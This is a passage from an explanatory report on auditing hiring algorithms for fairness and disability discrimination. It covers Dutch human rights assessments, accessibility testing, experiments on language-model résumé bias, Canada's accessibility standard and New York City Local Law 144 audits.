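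That instruction is stronger than anything in the other two, but it applies less often than it seems to, because the team only reaches those questions if legislation and case law haven't settled whether the interference is justified. Where equal treatment law covers the problem, the team instead checks whether the algorithm meets the law's conditions for justification, and may make this an action point for later. At the end, the team gives advice, and a senior official or politician decides whether to use the algorithm and which remaining risks to accept.

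Dutch public bodies have had some freedom about whether to do an IAMA. In 2022 the lower house of parliament asked the government to make it compulsory for algorithms that evaluate people or make decisions about them. In a later parliamentary document published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the responsible minister still only recommended it, and said the ministry was exploring how to make human rights assessments more binding for some types of algorithm. The new version of the IAMA aligns with the EU's AI Act, according to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026). Article 27 of the act will require public bodies, among others, to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them. The AI Omnibus postponed this duty as well, to December 2027.

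### How teams use them

Madaio and colleagues designed their checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They began with 14 interviews, then showed a draft to participants in 27 workshops. Participants put sticky notes beside items they wanted to change and used coloured dots to mark those that would be easy or difficult for their teams.

The researchers found that fairness work mostly depended on individuals who cared about it. One engineer said colleagues occasionally spotted a problem and worked out a fix among themselves, without any process. Another participant described having to be the "annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried that speaking up would hurt their careers. Many thought a formal checklist would help, because when time runs short, teams first drop work that is outside the official process.

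But several also feared that teams would tick the boxes and believe they had dealt with fairness. One had seen this happen with security checklists. Pilots in the 1980s also missed critical actions because they skipped or bundled pre-flight checks they considered redundant, which contributed to crashes.

In a follow-up study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations. Three of the practitioners had already used the checklist. Each participant adapted it to their own work while thinking aloud. They expected product or project managers to do most of the adapting, but few knew who would decide whether an answer was good enough. One liked the item about who gains and loses power through a system, but predicted that colleagues would ask, "Well, what do I do about that?"

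The conversations were still useful. A data science manager in health care said that discussing early on whether to include race or gender in a model prevented arguments later, because the team could refer back to that discussion. The manager also called the checklist a tool for people who engage "in good faith", and didn't know how to get companies to do that.

Some teams add fairness questions to a process that management already enforces. In *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) studied 23 practitioners from 17 companies and found that the practitioners often "piggybacked" on privacy assessments when they lacked resources or incentives for fairness work. This ensures that someone considers the questions, but the practitioners worried that it might compromise the fairness work. Privacy reviewers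 might confirm that the supermarket chain stores applicants' ages securely without checking whether it rejects the older applicants.

The checklist's second stage assumes that an employer can define and inspect the data behind its hiring tool. An employer that builds the tool on a supplier's language model can't do this. Gerards and colleagues warn that it is usually impossible to know what data such a model was trained on or what bias it contains. The employer can still test the finished tool, so the later stages become more important.

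#### Ten completed Dutch assessments

The interviews show what practitioners think of checklists. The best recent evidence of what they write on them comes from the Netherlands. Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), consultants commissioned by the Dutch interior ministry, graded 570 answers in ten completed IAMAs (human rights impact assessments for algorithms) from five public bodies. All ten used the 2021 version.

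In four of the assessments, the organisation answered the great majority of questions fully and gave reasons. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. The part on data and algorithms was the weakest. The evaluators graded 39% of its answers incomplete, compared with 35% in the part on human rights, which they consider the most important.

Organisations had particular trouble with the questions about bias. They often left them blank or interpreted them in very different ways, and many wrote about the quality of their data instead. The evaluators suspect that people thought good data must also be unbiased. That is a serious mistake for a hiring tool, because a company's records of whom it hired over the past ten years may be accurate and still reflect a preference for men. Version 2 was meant to be clearer, but its form still contains open questions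 about "assumptions and bias" with no definition beside them.

Other answers described a procedure when the question was about a result. For example, some organisations explained who assesses the quality of the data but not what that person found. Organisations often answered questions about the effects on citizens by describing the effects on the organisation. In six of the ten assessments, the organisation did not fully explain who was responsible for the algorithm after its completion.

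Ten assessments are too few to represent Dutch government, and the sample probably makes it look better than it is. Only five of the dozens of organisations the ministry invited took part, perhaps because they trusted the quality of their own work. These organisations also handed over six privacy assessments, all completed reasonably or very well, so laziness seems an unlikely explanation for the poor answers. Dutch officials have years of practice with data protection law but much less with the wider human rights questions, so some of the weaknesses may disappear with training and experience.

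### True answers and the power to stop

The main criticism of checklists is that a completed one doesn't show whether the answers are true. In the Dutch evaluation, Blijden and colleagues could judge whether an answer addressed the question and was consistent with the others, but not whether it matched the real algorithm. An organisation could therefore have received the top grade for a detailed, well-argued and false account of its data. Under Canada's scoring, too, a false answer earns the same points as a true one unless someone requests the evidence.

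Defenders reply that this misunderstands the purpose of checklists, which is to give staff a legitimate reason to raise problems. Participants in the 2020 study compared this to a "big red button" that anyone could press without being labelled a troublemaker. Some had already seen it work for accessibility. One said that teams used to ship products despite accessibility problems, but "now they definitely block shipping". Similarly, research on surgical checklists found that nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced them, and that surgeons were more likely to listen.

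All the organisations in the Dutch evaluation, even those whose written answers were poor, said that the IAMA had started an ethical discussion. Privacy-Web's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten* describes a similar result from pilots at 15 government organisations. Participants often arrived sceptical but came to value the mix of legal, ethical and technical views, though some found the process time-consuming.

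The evidence that checklists stop bad systems is much weaker. The accessibility example depended on managers who let a failed check delay a product, and participants in the 2024 study didn't know who had that authority for fairness. One wondered whether it should be a senior manager or someone with expertise in fairness. In the Dutch interviews, organisations said that the assessment may come too late to discuss why they want an algorithm, because by then it already exists. Neither study of the AI Fairness Checklist tracked whether using it changed a product. A checklist that can't stop a product may even do harm if staff see their concerns written down and assume that someone will act on them.

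A rejected applicant benefits from a frank discussion inside the company only if it changed the tool, and the completed checklist may not show whether it did. Amsterdam's Smart Check, software for flagging welfare applications, went through several such assessments and still treated groups unequally in live use.

Both problems have partial remedies. An organisation can name one person with the power to stop the project and have someone outside the team check the answers. It can also attach the calculation behind each fairness claim so that others can repeat it. An outsider who sees only the completed form can ask what the organisation changed or abandoned because of it. If the answer is "nothing", the system may have been fair from the start, but the form alone isn't evidence of that.

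## Checking accessibility and disability discrimination

ALTAI, the European self-assessment list, puts accessibility and unfair bias under the same heading, but a team has to test for them separately. An accessibility test shows whether disabled people can use a system, such as whether a blind applicant can fill in an online job application. A test for disability discrimination shows whether the system's decisions put disabled people at a disadvantage. A system can pass one and fail the other. An application form may work with a screen reader, which reads the page aloud, while the model that scores the form deducts points for the year an applicant spent in hospital. Another employer may score applications fairly but use a form that some disabled applicants can't submit.

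### Accessibility guidelines and automated checkers

Most accessibility tests compare a website or app with the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The current version, WCAG 2.2, dates from October 2023. Each requirement is at level A (the minimum), AA or AAA. A site conforms at level AA if it meets every requirement at levels A and AA. The UK government monitored public bodies' websites against those two levels, according to the Central Digital and Data Office's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021*.

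Under level A, an image that conveys information must have a text alternative that serves the same purpose, so that a screen reader can read it out. Under level AA, the contrast between ordinary text and its background must be at least 4.5 to 1, so light grey text on white, with a contrast of about 2.8 to 1, fails.

Software can calculate contrast from colour codes and find images with no text alternative, but it is much worse at judging whether a text alternative is useful. Suppose an aptitude test asks about a sales graph, and the text alternative is "graph". A checker that only checks whether text is present will pass the page, but a blind applicant won't be able to answer the question. The UK Department for Education's *Accessibility tools and testing* warns that tools "cannot identify every issue" and recommends testing with people who have different access needs.

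Automated checks are still worth running because they can cover far more pages than a person can. *How we made GOV.UK more accessible* (2020) describes how the team behind the British government's website had representative pages audited manually, then used a purpose-built tool to search the whole site for specific problems. The team also found problems that WCAG doesn't cover. A site can therefore have barriers that a checker misses, and others that remain even if it fully conforms to WCAG.

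#### The accessiBe case

Some companies have sold software as a way to skip most of this work. AccessiBe marketed a plug-in called accessWidget, claiming it could use AI to make any website comply with WCAG. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint alleging that these claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. The FTC alleged that the product failed to fix basic parts of websites, such as menus, headings, tables and images, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *AI Company Required to Pay $1 Million*. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had formatted articles and reviews to look like independent opinions and had not disclosed its connections to the reviewers.

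AccessiBe settled for $1 million, and the FTC made the order final in April 2025. The order bars the company from claiming that its automated products can make any website WCAG-compliant, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence. The FTC's allegations remain unproved. An employer whose careers site relies on a plug-in should still ask for test results from that site, because a vendor's general promise isn't evidence that the employer's application form works.

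#### Testing with disabled people

A conformance check tests whether a page meets each guideline, while a user test shows whether someone can finish a task. The UK's monitoring team does some of both. In *Websites need to be accessible to be inclusive* (2022), an accessibility specialist on the team describes detailed tests such as reporting a missed bin collection with a screen reader and booking a journey without a mouse. The team runs these tests on only a small number of sites. Specialists can carry them out, but people who depend on a screen reader every day may use it differently and notice other problems.

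For a hiring tool, the task should be the whole application, from the job advertisement to the confirmation message, including any request for an adjustment. Suppose five screen reader users try it. All five fill in the form, but three run out of time in the online test because they have to listen to each question before answering. The test may still conform to WCAG, which exempts time limits that are essential to the activity. A checker can't determine whether speed is essential to the job, so the employer has to. Five people are enough to reveal such a problem, but too few to estimate how many applicants it affects.

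### Why group statistics work badly for disability

A bias audit could treat disability like sex or race and compare selection rates. Local Law 144 doesn't require this, and an employer that tried it voluntarily would soon run into difficulties. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a company whose software scores recorded interviews, and 20 of them disclose a disability:

| Applicants | Number | Selected | Selection rate |
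|---|---|---|---|
| No disability disclosed | 980 | 490 | 50% |
| Disability disclosed | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| of whom deaf or hard of hearing | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| of whom with depression | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| of whom autistic | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| of whom blind or partially sighted | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| of whom with cerebral palsy | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The impact ratio for disabled applicants is 0.70, below the four-fifths threshold. But a fair tool that gave every applicant a 50% chance of selection would select seven or fewer of the 20 disabled applicants about 13% of the time by luck. A tool that gave each disabled applicant only a 35% chance would still select at least eight of them 40% of the time. The ratio would then be 0.8 or higher, so the tool would pass the test.

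The overall figure also combines people with very different needs. The tool rejected all six deaf applicants, which would happen only once in 64 times if each had a 50% chance of selection. With five small groups, one may well have an unusual result by chance, so this doesn't prove discrimination, but it is a good reason to check whether the software recognizes deaf people's speech. If the tool had selected ten of the other 14 disabled applicants, the overall rate would have been 50%, and an auditor who calculated only that rate would have seen nothing wrong.

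Many disabled applicants won't appear in the disabled group because they don't disclose their disability. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) reviews research showing that people weigh the risk of discrimination and stereotyping before they disclose. Those who don't disclose are among the 980 in the table, so the comparison group also contains disabled people. The 20 who disclosed may differ from other disabled applicants, for example because they needed an adjustment and had to ask for it.

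Selection rates can miss the worst accessibility failures, because an applicant who can't operate the form never submits an application to be counted. An auditor can look for these failures by comparing how many people started an application with how many finished, although the records may not show who was disabled.

Much of the harm to disabled people comes from the lack of an accommodation, meaning a change that lets them take part, such as captions or extra time. A deaf applicant might do well in an interview with accurate captions and badly without them, even if the same model scores both interviews. An employer should therefore record how many people asked for an accommodation, how many got the one they needed, and how long it took.

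Large vendors can overcome some of these problems. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study of an interactive hiring assessment with data on 400,000 people. The study compared candidates who had used accommodations for colour blindness, dyslexia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with those who had not, and found that the vendor's measures against bias were effective. The comparison was possible because the assessment recorded who used each accommodation, but it couldn't include people who needed an accommodation and didn't ask for one.

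### The "screen out" rule

US disability law does not depend on these statistics. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) prohibits employers from using tests or other selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" a disabled person or a class of disabled people, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Because screening out one person is enough, a deaf applicant who fails because software garbled the answers may have a claim even if the employer's other deaf applicants all passed.

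The ADA also requires reasonable accommodations during the application process. An employer may therefore have to change a test, or offer another way to take it, for someone whose disability makes the result misleading. The employer can't defend the test just by showing that it predicts performance for most people.

In May 2022 the EEOC published guidance on how the ADA applies to hiring software. One example was a chatbot that rejects applicants with long employment gaps, which may screen out people whose gap was caused by a disability. The guidance also warned employers about vendors who call a tool "bias-free", because the vendor may have tested only for bias by race or sex. The EEOC removed the guidance from its website in January 2025. The guidance never had the force of law, and its removal left the ADA unchanged, but employers lost the clearest federal explanation of how the ADA applies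 to software.

The Justice Department's attack on disparate impact is less of a threat to the ADA's rule on tests that screen out disabled applicants than to the EEOC's guidelines on race and sex, because Congress wrote the words "screen out" into the ADA itself. Applicants may still have to enforce the rule without federal help.

A complaint in California applies the rule to a test that may present no technical barrier. In October 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) asked the state's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring assessments. One of them, Emotify, is meant to measure emotional intelligence and has applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU alleges that the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people.

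An autistic applicant might have no trouble reading the questions or clicking the answers, so an accessibility test could find nothing wrong. If the ACLU is right, the problem is what Emotify measures. The complaint also argues that Emotify probably amounts to a medical examination or an inquiry about disability, which the ADA forbids before a conditional job offer. The press release gives no figures on how autistic applicants score, and the claims remain allegations. Much will depend on the job, because an employer could more easily justify testing how well applicants read faces when hiring a counsellor than when hiring a bookkeeper.

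### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

In 2025 a deaf employee of the financial software company Intuit alleged both kinds of failure in the same interview. Public Justice (2025), one of the groups representing her, announced that her lawyers had filed a complaint on 19 March with Colorado's Civil Rights Division and the EEOC. The complaint names Intuit and HireVue, the hiring software vendor whose outside audit covered a single assessment.

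The employee, identified as D.K., is a Pawnee woman who speaks English with a deaf accent. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she had worked for Intuit for five tax seasons, earned a bonus every year, and helped lead a team of about 400 tax associates for three of those seasons. In 2023 she warned the head of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's video interviews might exclude disabled applicants. When she applied to become a seasonal manager the next year, Intuit told her to complete a HireVue video interview.

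D.K. asked for a human captioner so that she could follow the spoken questions. Intuit replied that HireVue's software had subtitles, but she found no option to turn them on when she began the interview. She used her web browser's automatic captions instead, which made more mistakes, especially with complicated words. Intuit rejected her in August 2024. The following month, she received an email with advice to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

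The complaint's claim about captions concerns whether D.K. could use the system, and its other main claim concerns her score. According to the complaint, the software transcribes an applicant's speech, interprets the text with a language model, and scores the answer. A transcription error can therefore lower the score even if the later steps treat every transcript alike. The ACLU cites a study in which several speech recognition systems performed ten times worse for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, getting half their words wrong on average. It also alleges that Intuit knew of the risk because another of its programs had misrecognized D.K.'s speech years earlier and reported that she was not following her customer service script.

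Both companies denied the allegations, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI-based assessment for this interview. If that is correct, transcription errors can't have lowered D.K.'s score, though this wouldn't affect the claim about captions. The complaint contains no score or transcript. D.K. inferred from the email's return address and generic wording that software had produced the feedback. Neither agency has announced a finding.

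An auditor could test the claim about scoring without waiting for many deaf applicants. Deaf and hearing speakers could record the same prepared answers, and the auditor could compare the transcripts with the scripts, then compare the two groups' scores. If the software gave the deaf speakers lower scores for the same words, the employer would know that its tool was penalising their speech.

### Experiments with résumés and language models

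Many employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to rank résumés. Researchers can test such a model by changing only what a résumé reveals about disability, and they can run the test repeatedly to avoid the problem of small samples.

#### A stronger résumé that lost

Glazko and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind in 2024, using GPT-4. They took a computer science student's CV and made six enhanced versions, each with an extra award, scholarship, panel appearance and student membership related to a disability. For example, one version mentioned membership of a national association of deaf students. They then asked GPT-4 to rank the original against each enhanced version for a research job, ten times per version. The enhanced CV was stronger, so it should have ranked first every time, but it did so in only 15 of 60 rankings.

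The researchers also tested a customised GPT-4 that they had instructed to avoid ableist bias (prejudice against disabled people) and to understand disability justice. It preferred the enhanced CV in 37 of 60 trials, but the improvement varied:

| Disability mentioned | Enhanced CV ranked first by GPT-4 | By the customised version |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability" only | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
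| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Testing only the general word "disability" would have made it seem that the instructions had solved the problem. In its explanations, GPT-4 described one candidate's research focus as "a bit narrower" because of the items about cerebral palsy, and it tended to credit the autistic candidate with less leadership, even though that candidate had an additional leadership award.

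The experiment used one CV, one job and a model that is now several generations old. Ten trials are too few to show whether GPT-4 treated blindness better than depression. The model was also unreliable in general. When Glazko and colleagues gave it two identical CVs, it declared a tie in only seven of ten trials. These weaknesses limit what the study can show about current software, but the method is cheap enough for any employer to copy.

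#### Answering the disability question

Job applications often include a form that asks whether the applicant has a disability. Kamruzzaman and Kim tested what happens when a language model is given the answer. They gave five small models three applicants with the same name, sex, race and qualifications. One answered that they had a disability, now or in the past, one answered that they had never had one, and one declined to answer. The researchers repeated this for 16 occupations, using about 102,000 samples.

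All five models chose the applicant without a disability most often. Declining to answer the disability question did not reliably protect applicants with disabilities. Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose applicants who declined to answer more often than those who disclosed a disability, while GPT-4o mini did the opposite. One of Mistral's explanations cited a "no" to the disability question as evidence that the applicant had "built a career without needing accommodations".

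The design exaggerates the likely effect in real hiring. The models had to pick one of three people with identical qualifications, so even a slight preference could decide every case. When qualifications differ, the same preference would matter less often. Employers can prevent this particular problem by not giving the model the form.

Every sign of disability is hard to remove from a résumé. In the experiment by Glazko and colleagues, the signs were in the awards and memberships, and an applicant who deleted them would lose evidence of achievement. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about proxies and describes disability bias in résumé screening as underexamined.

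#### A small average penalty

The largest of these experiments found a much smaller effect. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 language models on 177 occupations, with 70,800 comparisons per model. Each comparison paired two candidates with different qualifications, and each résumé stated whether the candidate reported a disability. This let the researchers estimate how much the disability label mattered after accounting for education, experience and skills.

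Twenty of the models had gone through the final stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and respect human norms. On average, these models chose disabled candidates 6% less often than equally qualified candidates without a disability. The same models favoured women and Black candidates. Results for disability varied a lot between models, and some favoured disabled candidates, so an employer can't use the average to predict what its own model will do. The models tested include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer versions have since superseded.

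A 6% difference corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.94, which easily passes the four-fifths rule. The gap would also be nearly impossible to detect in most employers' records. If a tool selected 50% of other applicants and 47% of disabled ones, an auditor would need more than 2,000 disabled applicants to have a good chance of distinguishing the gap from luck. But the same gap would deprive many people of an interview over millions of applications.

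Wang and colleagues also compared the models with human employers. In earlier experiments with fictitious applications, disabled applicants got 41% fewer positive responses from real companies. Software may therefore be an improvement on the recruiters it replaces, although the companies could ignore every application, whereas the models always had to choose one of two candidates. The models also saw only a general statement about disability. Given how much GPT-4's rankings varied, the average penalty could be small even if the penalty for autism or deafness were large.

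The final stage of training seems to have increased the penalty for disability, which more than doubled across ten pairs of models that differed only in whether they had gone through that stage. The researchers suggest an explanation based on Olmo 3, the only model family in the study with fully public training data. Its safety examples mentioned disability nearly as often as race or gender, but advocated equality for disabled people 34% less often than for women and 40% less often than for racial groups. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers didn't test it by retraining a model on more balanced examples.

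#### What models write about disabled candidates

A model can also influence a recruiter through its comments. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models write 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about an applicant for a job as a teacher or software developer. The applicants were blind, were autistic or had cerebral palsy, apart from a comparison profile with no stated identity. The researchers looked for eight kinds of harmful language, such as questioning a person's competence because of a disability or valuing them mainly for improving the company's diversity figures. At least one kind appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those about the comparison profile.

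The prompt behind these figures made the disability prominent, so the models were likely to discuss it. The definition of harm is also broad enough to include the remark that with the right tools, disabled people "can be just as productive as anyone else", which some recruiters would consider supportive. The experiment did not measure whether the models would have hired fewer disabled people. Still, some comments were plainly damaging, such as one asking how a blind teacher would manage a classroom.

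Phutane and colleagues then ran the conversations through widely used filters for toxic language, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, and none flagged anything. A vendor that relies on such a filter to check for disability bias will miss most of this language because it contains no insults.

### People far from the average

Better data can fix some of these failures. A speech recognition system trained on more recordings of deaf speakers should make fewer mistakes with their speech. But Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, argues that part of the problem would remain, because systems that learn from statistics work worst for people who are far from the average, as disabled people often are. According to the centre's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems Standard*, the centre drafted Canada's standard on AI and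 accessibility, and Treviranus chaired the committee that developed the final version. The standard calls this problem "statistical discrimination" and states that proportional representation in the data cannot solve it.

In a simplified example, a company trains a model on data from 1,000 past employees. Ten of them used screen readers, the same proportion as among the company's applicants. All 1,000 employees took a timed test. Of the 990 who didn't use screen readers, 495 were slow, and 396 of those later did badly in the job. The ten screen reader users were also slow, because they had to listen to the questions, but all ten did well in the job.

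If the model rejects every slow applicant, it is wrong about 109 people (all ten screen reader users and 99 others). If it accepts them all, it is wrong about 396. A model that minimises its mistakes will therefore reject slow applicants, including every screen reader user. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the model would learn the same rule, because rejecting slow applicants would produce 1,090 mistakes and accepting them 3,960.

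The company could fix this case by adding screen reader use to the model's data, or by giving applicants who use screen readers more time. That works for a common need that someone has thought of, but less well for an applicant with low vision, a tremor and an unusual career, because the data may contain nobody similar. The 2023 study of 400,000 candidates suggests that vendors can treat some well-defined groups fairly, so Treviranus's argument is strongest for people with rare or multiple disabilities. The best safeguard for them may be to make the decision differently.

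### What Canada's standard and the EU's AI Act require

In December 2025, the federal body Accessibility Standards Canada published *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2), a voluntary standard that covers both accessibility and discrimination. An organisation must follow its requirements only if it chooses to conform or if a law or contract requires it.

The standard's accessibility requirements cover the people who build and oversee AI systems as well as those who use them. A blind auditor, for example, should be able to operate the monitoring software. Systems and their outputs must meet the relevant parts of EN 301 549, a European technical standard whose requirements for websites are similar to WCAG's. Before using a system that affects disabled people, an organisation must pay disabled people or their organisations to test it. Before buying a system,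 an organisation must have neutral experts verify its accessibility and fairness.

To address discrimination, organisations must report separate performance results for disabled people and monitor what happens to them in practice. They must also keep a public registry of harms, contested decisions and reported barriers, including those from decisions that seem minor. The registry is a sensible response to small numbers. If three deaf applicants report the same captioning fault, an employer can investigate it, even though a selection rate based on three people would be almost meaningless. If a system no longer meets the accessibility or fairness criteria, the organisation must stop using it until it has fixed the problem.

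The standard's most far-reaching rules address statistical discrimination. Organisations may not subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions unless they give informed consent and have access to an equivalent alternative. A person with relevant expertise can make or supervise the alternative decision, which must be comparable in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience. If D.K.'s employer had followed this rule, she could have asked for an interview with a person. She told her lawyers she was afraid that asking the employer to waive the HireVue interview might hurt her chances.

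When applicants must request an alternative to an automated process, some may be afraid to ask. They may have to reveal a disability to get it, and they may suspect that the human process is slower or less generous. Accessibility Standards Canada partly addresses this by extending the choice to everyone affected, so asking for a person need not reveal a disability. An employer could test whether the two routes are equivalent by comparing their waiting times and selection rates.

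The standard is also hard to audit because it sets no numerical limits. Organisations are left to agree on thresholds for unacceptable harm with national disability groups. The reason given in the introduction is that disabled people's needs vary too much, and the technology changes too much, for technical precision. With different thresholds, two organisations could both claim to conform while tolerating very different levels of harm. A reader should ask which thresholds they chose, who agreed to them, and what the registry contains.

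The EU's AI Act has a narrower accessibility duty, but it will be binding. Article 16 requires providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to meet the accessibility requirements of two existing EU directives, one on public bodies' websites and apps and the other on certain products and services. The duty concerns whether people can use the system, so a provider could satisfy it with a fully accessible interview platform that still gave deaf applicants lower scores. The act's rules on biased data and equality law would apply to that problem instead. The AI Omnibus also postponed the accessibility duty until December 2027.

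## Collecting outcome data and group labels

To calculate selection rates, an auditor must know what the software decided about each applicant and which group the applicant belongs to. Employers usually have the decisions on file, but many don't know their applicants' race, sex or disability. To compare errors, the auditor must also know which decisions were wrong, but the records may show only whom someone already suspected.

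### Which records to use

Under Local Law 144's regulations, historical data is what employers collect while using a tool on real candidates, and test data is any other data. *§ 5-302 Data Requirements* in the Rules of the City of New York lets an auditor use test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The city has never defined that phrase. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection leaves the judgment to the auditor in its answers to employers' questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

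An employer with ample records covering three years can't use test data instead. An employment agency with only six months of records may use test data or pool its records with those of other organisations that use the same tool. An organisation can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributes its own records or has never used the tool. The organisations in the pool don't have to hire for the same type of job.

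Pooling gives the auditor more people in each group, but it can hide a disparity at one employer. For example, a small firm's tool might select 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, an impact ratio of 0.5. If the vendor pools these records with those of larger clients, whose tools selected half of 9,900 women and half of 9,900 men, the ratio becomes 0.996, and the small firm can publish that figure. Such differences between employers are plausible even with identical software, because employers often choose their own thresholds for advancing a candidate.

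The city doesn't specify how recent the data in each yearly audit must be. A vendor that changed its model in June could still supply records from the previous winter, and the audit would then describe a model no longer in use. If the auditor uses only part of the historical data, the summary should explain why.

The city sets no standards for test data either. The audit summary only has to explain why the auditor didn't use historical data and how the test data was produced. With good test data, auditors can answer questions that they can't answer from an employer's records, for example by having deaf and hearing speakers record the same interview answers.

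### What 116 published audits used

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on the work, partly because the city keeps no public collection of audits. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each of a particular tool and position. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though they probably missed some audits.

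Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't identify the type of data in the other 9%.

Some of the test data provided no evidence about the tools. In some audits, a Python function generated the applicants' scores at random. If an auditor draws every group's scores from the same range, the groups will have similar scoring rates regardless of how the real tool behaves. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate, as in an audit of an image analysis system sold by HackerRank, which makes coding tests for job applicants.

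When audits used historical data, readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. Gerchick and colleagues call these matches "silent duplicates". Two entries had to have the same tool, group and number of applications to count as a match, and usually also the same impact ratio and data dates.

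All the duplicates came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, and all but one involved HireVue tools. They don't show that anyone broke the rules, since pooling could have produced them. But a JetBlue applicant who read the airline's audit couldn't tell whether the figures described JetBlue's applicants, Pfizer's or both.

The researchers also couldn't identify the job in 62% of audits, or the date when the employer began using the tool in 86%. The law requires employers to publish that date. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some successors appeared to reuse data from the same period. Employers or auditors often posted the new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results.

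#### The ratios they reported

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. When the researchers counted comparisons by sex, by race and by combinations of the two as separate sets of results, 23% of the sets contained a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone, so an employer that compared only women and men would have missed them all.

In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the tool selected members of a non-white group, or scored them above the median, at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The other 59% showed no clear pattern. Some low ratios may be due to chance, because combining sex and race produces many small groups.

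The 53% figure is compatible with the finding in *Null Compliance* that 96% of 386 published ratios were above 0.8. Those ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report, so a report can easily contain one below 0.8 even if nearly all its others are higher.

Some auditors also calculated the ratios differently. Under the city's formula no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of audits had at least one ratio above 1. Most of these were DCI audits of HireVue tools. Because of how those audits combined data, the comparison group was sometimes not the one with the highest selection rate. Dividing by a lower rate raises every ratio, which can lift a group's ratio above 0.8.

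### Applicants with no recorded race or sex

Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several it was missing for more than half. Employers must publish the number of applicants with missing data, but they don't have to publish how the tool treated them.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these applicants could change the results. For a given group, they assumed that every unlabelled applicant belonged to it. They then calculated its selection rate twice, as if the tool had rejected all the unlabelled applicants and as if it had selected them all:

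*selected / (known members + unlabelled) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unlabelled) / (known members + unlabelled)*

Dividing both limits by the comparison group's rate, which they held fixed, gives the lowest and highest possible impact ratios. For example, suppose that a tool selects 40 of a group's 100 known members, the comparison rate is 0.5, and 50 applicants are unlabelled:

| Assumption about the 50 unlabelled applicants | Group's selection rate | Impact ratio |
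|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.80 |
| All belong to the group, all rejected | 40 of 150 (26.7%) | 0.53 |
| All belong to the group, all selected | 90 of 150 (60%) | 1.20 |
| 10 belong to the group, all rejected | 40 of 110 (36.4%) | 0.73 |
| 10 belong to the group, all selected | 50 of 110 (45.5%) | 0.91 |

The published ratio of 0.80 just meets the four-fifths rule, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20. At 1.20, the group would have a higher selection rate than the comparison group.

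Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the number of unlabelled applicants could have been below 0.8. The actual share may be lower, because the unlabelled applicants can't all belong to every group at once and a tool is unlikely to have rejected all of them.

The researchers also tried the milder assumption that the unlabelled applicants had the same mix of groups as the labelled ones. The last two rows of the table show this for a group that makes up a fifth of the labelled applicants, and so a fifth of the 50. On this assumption, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers doubted that the assumption would hold in practice, because people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it. Even the lower of the two percentages is too high for a reader to ignore the missing applicants, although neither is an estimate of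 how many tools failed the four-fifths rule.

The bounds are almost useless for very small groups. Many audits included few or no Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants, so with even a handful of missing labels, the ratio could take almost any value.

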